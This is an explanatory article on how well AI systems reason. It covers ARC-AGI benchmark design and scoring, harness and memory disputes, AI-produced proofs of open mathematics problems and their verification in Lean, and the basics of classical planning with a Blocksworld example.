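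Shuffling the statements in a logic problem is a cleaner surface change, because it cannot affect the answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that shuffling made reasoning models significantly less accurate. In the same study, repeating a problem's 50 statements with different names made it about as hard for the models as 100 unrelated statements, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition. Reasoning models were therefore still sensitive to superficial changes in early 2026. They may still have been reasoning, since a person might also find a shuffled argument harder to follow.

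Changes of name and number barely affected the best models even in 2024, and the large swings on the Alice problems had mostly disappeared in o1-preview and o3-mini. Sensitivity to the order of statements persisted into 2026. The near-total failures on new combinations come from small models or models with narrow extra training, so they are poor evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. Testing those models on the published Alice or GSM-Symbolic questions would not settle this, because the questions may have been in their training data. OMEGA's programs can generate new problems, but developers could use the same programs to generate matching training data.

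## Can AI systems work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

Testers who cannot rely on published questions can write new ones by hand and keep them secret, as in Chollet's ARC tests. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. The best AI systems scored below 1% on them in March 2026 and almost 100% in September, though part of that rise came from letting a model keep its reasoning between moves.

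### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. A program can become good at chess through its programmers' knowledge or through millions of practice games, so its skill at chess doesn't show that it could learn a different game quickly.

His formula measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Leaving out the weights for how much each task and skill level matters, and the average over possible courses of training,

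intelligence = average over tasks of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Generalization difficulty, priors and experience are each a fraction of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalization difficulty is the fraction missing from the shortest program that solves the training examples. Priors are the fraction a system has before it starts, and experience is the fraction it gains from practice.

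Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long, and 600 of those bits are missing from the shortest program that fits the practice games. The difficulty is 600/1,000, or 0.6. A player who starts with 200 relevant bits and gains 100 from practice scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1), or 2. A player who starts with 500 bits and gains 300 scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.75, even though both end up playing equally well.

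No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate this score directly. The ARC tests are a practical substitute. They give every solver very little experience and are designed to require only knowledge that all people share, such as that objects persist and can collide.

### Puzzles on a grid

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the first grid might contain a blue outline and the second the same outline filled in with yellow. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules. The fill colour might depend on the shape of the outline, with a key in one corner matching colours to shapes. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds to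 solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

People also get many of these puzzles wrong. LeGris et al. (2024) found that, on average, adults recruited online solved 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and 64% of the public evaluation puzzles. But for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the answer within three attempts.

AI systems did much worse for years. In 2020 the winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models that answered without working through the problem also did badly. Scores rose quickly only after OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now makes the tests. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%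 on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, repeating this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt did not mention ARC or any link between numbers and colours. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised the model's score.

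### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls may include up to five keys, an undo action and clicking on a cell. The player has to work out what each control does and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

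In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to turn and dip it in the right order to copy a picture shown in the top left corner. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones add rules and combine them with the old ones. Nothing happens until the player moves, so quick reactions don't help.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. To prevent success by luck, they required that random moves solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the tutorials.

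The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. Both unpublished sets are harder than the public games and deliberately different from them, so a high score on the public games is weaker evidence than the same score on the semi-private set. *Schema* (2026) points out that academics can generally use only the public games, which have 183 levels.

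### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. For each level that it completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>.

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to system actions to penalize systems that try everything until something works. If the human figure is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

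Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and uncompleted levels score zero. A system that completes the first three of a game's six levels at human speed scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%, while one that completes all six but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. In official tests, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the system that needed 100 would score nothing.

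At launch, the human figure was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten first-time players, and a level score could not exceed 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) reports that the foundation switched to the median player on 14 April 2026. It counts only players who completed the level, and uses the slower of the middle two if their number is even. A level can now score up to 115%, but a whole game still can't score above 100%.

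ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the second-best player, and someone who easily beat the human figure on every level but one still could not score 100%. The foundation estimated the combined effect of both changes at about half a percentage point, but the first AI scores were also small. The Decoder reported 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at launch, and the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.50%.

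### What the human score means

ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one, which was a condition for including it. The testers were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. On the public games, they completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

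OpenAI used the foundation's records to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48%. The company made this estimate while arguing that the test understated its own model's ability, but the result is consistent with the completion figures. Comparing a model's score of below 1% with a typical person's 48% is fairer than comparing it with 100%, though the gap is still very large.

The forum commenter momom2 went further and accused the foundation of choosing a measure that guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them, making the result almost pass or fail. The criticism about human scores is fair, because the human figure comes only from people who completed the level. Calling the result almost pass or fail goes too far for single levels, since a system that takes 25% more actions than the median player still gets 64% of the points. However, the formula does give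 a slow but successful player a score close to that of one who never understood the game.

### How models misread the games

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recordings of the two models playing, along with their written reasoning. Staff wrote out the correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and then checked the findings by hand.

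Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out what the action was for. In cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these facts into a plan for copying the picture, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to smash bricks. Models likened other games to Tetris, Frogger or Pong and wasted moves testing rules from those games. Models make a similar mistake when they give the usual answer to an altered word problem, but here the tester hadn't based the game on a familiar one.

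Sometimes a model completed a level without working out its rules. In ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough that the error didn't matter, but level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus treated its earlier success as proof of the theory, kept clicking the targets to fill them, and never recovered.

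Opus discovered how things moved more quickly than GPT-5.5, but tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but did not act on them. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, it described the mirror effect but then suggested the game might be Tetris, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

The recordings are better evidence of what went wrong than of why. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not available from the scored runs, so the foundation had to use a separate mode that encouraged the model to explain itself. A simpler explanation for some of its indecision is that the harness may have prevented it from remembering what it had already concluded.

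### From 1% to 63%

Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model to exceed 1% on ARC-AGI-3, scoring 1.5%. At about that time, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to invite models to write notes for their next turn, but it didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores from March are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones. Scores kept rising among the models that followed, which were tested with the new prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. On 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

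All these scores come from the semi-private games and the foundation's standard harness, in which the model selects what to write down for later turns. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which used OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these were different tests and that the proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a large improvement for one company's models within a few months.

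### What Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's notes contained rules for the whole game and plans based on them, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to produce. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, one note recorded the current level and the length of each mechanism. Another listed which cells to click to rotate or extend them, and a third gave an ordered plan to extend one mechanism to 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1.

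Earlier models had also written such notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and compact. A note like this is a simple world model, a representation of how the game responds to actions. A player can use it to work out the result of several moves without trying them.

In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run code, and it built software for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. In ka59, Opus 4.7 had lacked such a check and kept a theory that no longer fitted the game.

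With OpenAI's memory system and the highest reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won.

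The notes are not proof that writing them caused the success. Nobody has reported how Astra performs under the same conditions without its shorthand. In the runs that scored above 96%, the foundation could not read most of the reasoning because it was hidden inside OpenAI's system.

Action counts also leave out the cost of running the model. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learns more efficiently than a typical person, but it is far more expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

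### How much a model may remember

The argument about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still read its past moves and the short notes it had left, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time.

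The harness also removed the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about 40 frames, even at one character per cell. Opus 4.7 was still on the second level of ar25 after more than 200 moves.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. These scores are not comparable with its official 7.8%, which comes from the harder semi-private games.

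One of ARC Prize's two reasons for using a plain harness was to compare companies' systems fairly. According to The Decoder, it told OpenAI that official scores therefore use a standard method, without settings specific to one provider. The two disagreed partly over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface that lacked some features, which would have made the comparison less fair than it intended.

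The other reason is that people can build their own knowledge of the games into a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the test would then partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designers. To show how easy this is, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

The paper's main evidence is an experiment with a harness from Duke University, which let a model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. In a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Decoder described tr87 as a known environment and bp35 as an unfamiliar one. The paper concludes that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen games.

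But the paper says that the researchers built their harnesses around three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. If so, tr87 and bp35 were both new to the harness, and it helped greatly with tr87. People also found bp35 much harder than tr87. Only two of 14 completed it, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could read the frames and submit moves correctly, but it is weak evidence that a general tool for searching past moves fails on new games.

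OpenAI's two settings are even less open to the charge of hidden help, because they contain nothing about the games and the company uses them in its ordinary products. The objection about comparability does still apply to them. After Astra's release, the foundation decided to publish both kinds of score for every model. In its table of Astra's results, memory makes far more difference than how long the model reasons:

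| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game, but in the standard harness it often lost what it had worked out. ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI system should manage with visible notes alone. That is a reasonable demand, but the human testers didn't have to meet it. Although they had no notepad, they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. In that respect, the runs with OpenAI's memory system are closer to the conditions in which people played.

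Other harnesses also raised scores, some by giving the model more than memory. The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30%, completed every level with a harness that Nvidia built. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that completed all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for the games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96% with those manuals. This result is useful for getting a cheaper model to do a job that a stronger one has mastered, but the manuals gave Gemini the rules that ARC-AGI-3 requires players to discover.

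Giving an AI system more help does not always improve its performance. Tufa Labs won a prize for open-source agents in June 2026 with a small Qwen model that played by writing and running code. The company told ARC Prize that the model did worse with specialized tools than when it was left to improvise.

### What the games leave out

By November 2026, ARC Prize listed perfect or almost perfect scores for models from three companies: GPT-6.2 (100%), Gemini 4 Carbon (99.1%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.7%). Its table doesn't show which harness produced each score, but scores this high probably depended on the providers' memory systems, as Astra's did.

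Smaller models were still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. A model can therefore be good at inferring rules from examples chosen for it but almost unable to find them by experimenting.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It points out that the games are deterministic and closed. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial can establish what a key does. A shopkeeper who changes a price and sells more the next day can't tell whether the price was the cause. The games also always have a solution, and a player who finds it moves on to the next level, which is clearer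 confirmation of a correct theory than most real tasks provide.

Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation has released the software it uses to build the games, which runs them at more than 2,000 frames per second, so a company could generate similar games and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the official ranking is for systems without such preparation, but outsiders can't check this. In Chollet's formula, this practice would add to a system's priors and lower its intelligence for a given level of skill. But it would raise the ARC-AGI-3 score, which only counts actions during the test. The model would still have to discover the rules of each secret game rather than just recall an answer, but its success would be weaker evidence of how it would perform in environments that don't resemble these games.

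A little more evidence comes from a demonstration cited by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel and its cards have their effects printed on them, so Sol had much less to discover than a player of cd82.

TBPN Digest (2026) reported that the foundation was already working on ARC-AGI-4 in March 2026, but the foundation's results table in late November still covered only the first three versions. After Astra's success, the foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

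## Can AI systems solve problems that nobody has solved?

A model that solves an open problem in mathematics cannot have memorized the whole solution, because nobody knew it. ARC games are different because their designers know how to win them.

Checking whether a problem is still unsolved takes care. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had actually found solutions that other people had already published.

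Even when an AI system really does solve an open problem, the solution alone doesn't establish whether it contains a new idea or combines known methods, or whether people helped by choosing the approach or by reporting only the attempts that worked.

Solving hard problems with known answers is weaker evidence that AI systems can solve problems nobody has solved. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and the people who wrote its problems already had the answers. The best AI score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could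 no longer separate the best models.

### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

AI companies usually announce their successes without disclosing how many problems their models failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured a success rate by fixing a list of problems in advance and giving every model the same budget. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures that seemed to him the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open. Each would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it.

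A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. A second program checked that the model had proved the agreed statement and had not added assumptions. The models worked without human help or internet access, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. They had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing or 72 hours.

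GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The testers ran Astra before OpenAI had published its prices and underestimated them by about half, so the attempts that used the whole budget actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra's failures are therefore stronger evidence of its limits than the budget suggests. The testers did not count a third solution because its actual cost, $405, was over budget.

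They also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five of the conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets have different sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
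| 126: prime factors of sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside networks | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many lines a network can have | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Luck played some part, since Astra failed twice on each of the last two problems. But it solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while all 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures failed.

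The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean code.

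In September, Epoch described AI breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures, a quarter of the list, had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single release of results by OpenAI. The total isn't a score on the test, because OpenAI used its own model and methods.

### New ideas or new combinations?

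Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that with *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Mathematicians had found sets in which it was about 22% of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any ε > 0 there are sets in which the largest number is at most ε2<sup>*n*</sup>. It built these sets with linear algebra, and Bloom then found what he considered a more natural way to express the argument.

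Astra's proof for problem 548, open since 1962, is short enough to outline. Take a network of *n* points and *m* lines, and a tree (a connected network without loops) that has *k* points. The conjecture is that the network must contain a copy of the tree if *m* is greater than (*k* − 2)*n*/2. Astra counted the ways to arrange the *n* points in order and mark one that is joined to the first. There are 2*m*(*n* − 1)! of them, since each line can supply the first point and the marked point in two ways, and the points after the first can come in any order. It then proved that if the network contains no copy of the tree, the count is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. So

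2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!,

and dividing by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A network with more lines must therefore contain the tree.

These proofs use familiar tools, but they may still contain new ideas. The choice to count those arrangements might be one. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that people also solve open problems by rearranging existing techniques, and that experts may need a long time to tell a significant idea from repackaged work.

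The reported proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is a clearer case of recombination. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single line is removed, some collection of loops covers every line exactly twice, as the six faces of a cube do for its twelve edges. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved it in just under an hour, using 64 copies of the model in parallel. Bloom called the proof very nice and said that someone could have found it in the 1980s, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. He traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper that OpenAI had not cited. He suspected that people had tried the obvious version of the approach, seen it fail and given up, while the model kept trying small variations. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026)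 reported that the model's instructions had told it not to give up. The Decoder described Bloom's assessment as the most detailed public one at the time and said that other mathematicians had yet to fully verify the proof.

Other AI results are harder to call routine. Quanta Magazine described one that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems. This result also combines existing mathematics, but a mathematician who made such a connection would get credit for a new idea. The leading models can evidently do more than the small Qwen models in OMEGA, which almost never found an unfamiliar strategy.

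### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased system had proved that this can happen. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. The result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, which the official problem permits.

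According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), OpenAI used about ten thousand agents, which found the proof after 88 hours. One estimate put the cost of the text they generated at about $22 million at retail prices. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the Lean version.

How much the agents relied on people's work is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on a closely related problem for almost a year, with help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI launched its effort in September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts he had put into Codex. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI told him that the model did not look up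 user data, but he said he got no answer about training. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a subtler kind of contamination, in which a model has seen most of the route to a solution but not the solution itself, though the lack of an answer is not evidence that the drafts were in the training data.

Lean's acceptance of a proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the simple theorem that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), instead.

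Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. In another step, the paper and the Lean code use different bounds and different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code does not verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

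The theorem therefore has strong support, but the paper needs ordinary peer review. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had independently compiled the code, examined its assumptions and confirmed that it states the official problem.

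On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have proved that the fluid equations can break down without any outside force. The same day, Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he said he did not yet fully understand. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the two teams has reported confirming that either proof's formal statement matches the real problem. The fluid proof also depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not yet released.

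### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it published about nine families for every 100 problems. Disclosing the number of problems was an improvement on August, when OpenAI announced ten results and acknowledged failures on other major problems but didn't say how many, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted.

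People seem to have played a smaller part here than in the Navier–Stokes effort. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro.

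Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. People have to check the rest by reading them. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. The Free Press Journal reported that nobody had independently verified the claims. The Erdős solutions in the collection are better supported where a Lean proof of the agreed statement exists, but most of the collection has no public verdict on whether the results are both correct and new.

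Later in October, OpenAI announced results on three more famous problems, including a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It showed this proof only to a committee of five outside physicists. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. They published about a million lines of Lean code, but the written proof was still secret when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* appeared.

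### Research without a proof checker

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The enzymes may work as Anthropic described, but the dispute is about who discovered them, and no experiment on the enzymes can settle that.

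Results in AI research also need human judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who had worked on the same questions, rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and these models are older than the one used for the October mathematics.

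### Does success depend on a verifier?

One explanation for this pattern is that AI systems succeed where a program can check their answers. They can then make thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes, and developers can use the same checks in training. Explicit counterexamples suit this method especially well because they can be very hard to find but easy to check by calculation. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5.

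A verifier is not enough by itself, since Astra had one during all 172 failed attempts on the Erdős conjectures. It may not be necessary during the search either. OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof before Astra wrote the Lean version, though they may have used other checks. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, the systems wrote ordinary proofs and thirty human experts refereed them. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one system's proof passed for seven of the ten problems. The problems were probably easier than the Erdős set, because their contributors had already solved them with short proofs. Training with verifiers may still have taught the models skills that they later used without one.

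Verifiers also affect which successes become known. A Lean proof can persuade mathematicians within days, but a new scientific theory might take years to be accepted, so AI systems could have had more success in other fields than is known so far. The two rejections in Kirgis's study are useful because they are judgements of failure, not just an absence of confirmed success. Unlike work on a conjecture, open-ended research has no verifier, and the researcher also has to decide what to measure and what the results mean. In the Erdős test, Bloom had already chosen the questions.

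The amount of existing theory may matter as much as the verifier. The Yang–Mills problem has two parts, and a mathematician could state either in Lean. OpenAI's model proved the first by building on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. The new proof does not help with the second part, which is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for that part and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

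## Can language models make valid plans?

A program can check a plan by simulating its actions one at a time. It rejects the plan if any action is impossible or if the last one does not reach the goal. Researchers can therefore give language models planning problems of any size and know exactly which answers are right.

### Three blocks on a table

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can be carried out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions are true when that action is carried out and the goal is true at the end. In classical planning, the simplest kind, a single agent knows the whole state and the result of every action is certain.

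The standard example is Blocksworld. Suppose block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only action is to move a block *x* from *y* to *z*. Its preconditions are that *x* is on *y* and that *x* and *z* are clear, with nothing on top of them. Afterwards, *x* is on *z* instead of *y*, *y* is clear, and *z* is not. The table has room for every block, so it always counts as clear.

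The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. Putting B on C first would achieve half the goal, but A would then be under two blocks and the solver would have to undo the move.

Now suppose someone replaces every word in the problem with an unrelated one:

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear | *x* owes *y*; *x* is calm |
| Action | move *x* from *y* to *z* | forgive *x* from *y* to *z* |
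| Start | C is on A; A and B are on the table; C, B and the table are clear | spoon owes lamp; lamp and river owe pepper; spoon, river and pepper are calm |
| Goal | A is on B; B is on C | lamp owes river; river owes spoon |
| Plan | move C from A to the table; move B from the table to C; move A from the table to B | forgive spoon from lamp to pepper; forgive river from pepper to spoon; forgive lamp from pepper to river |

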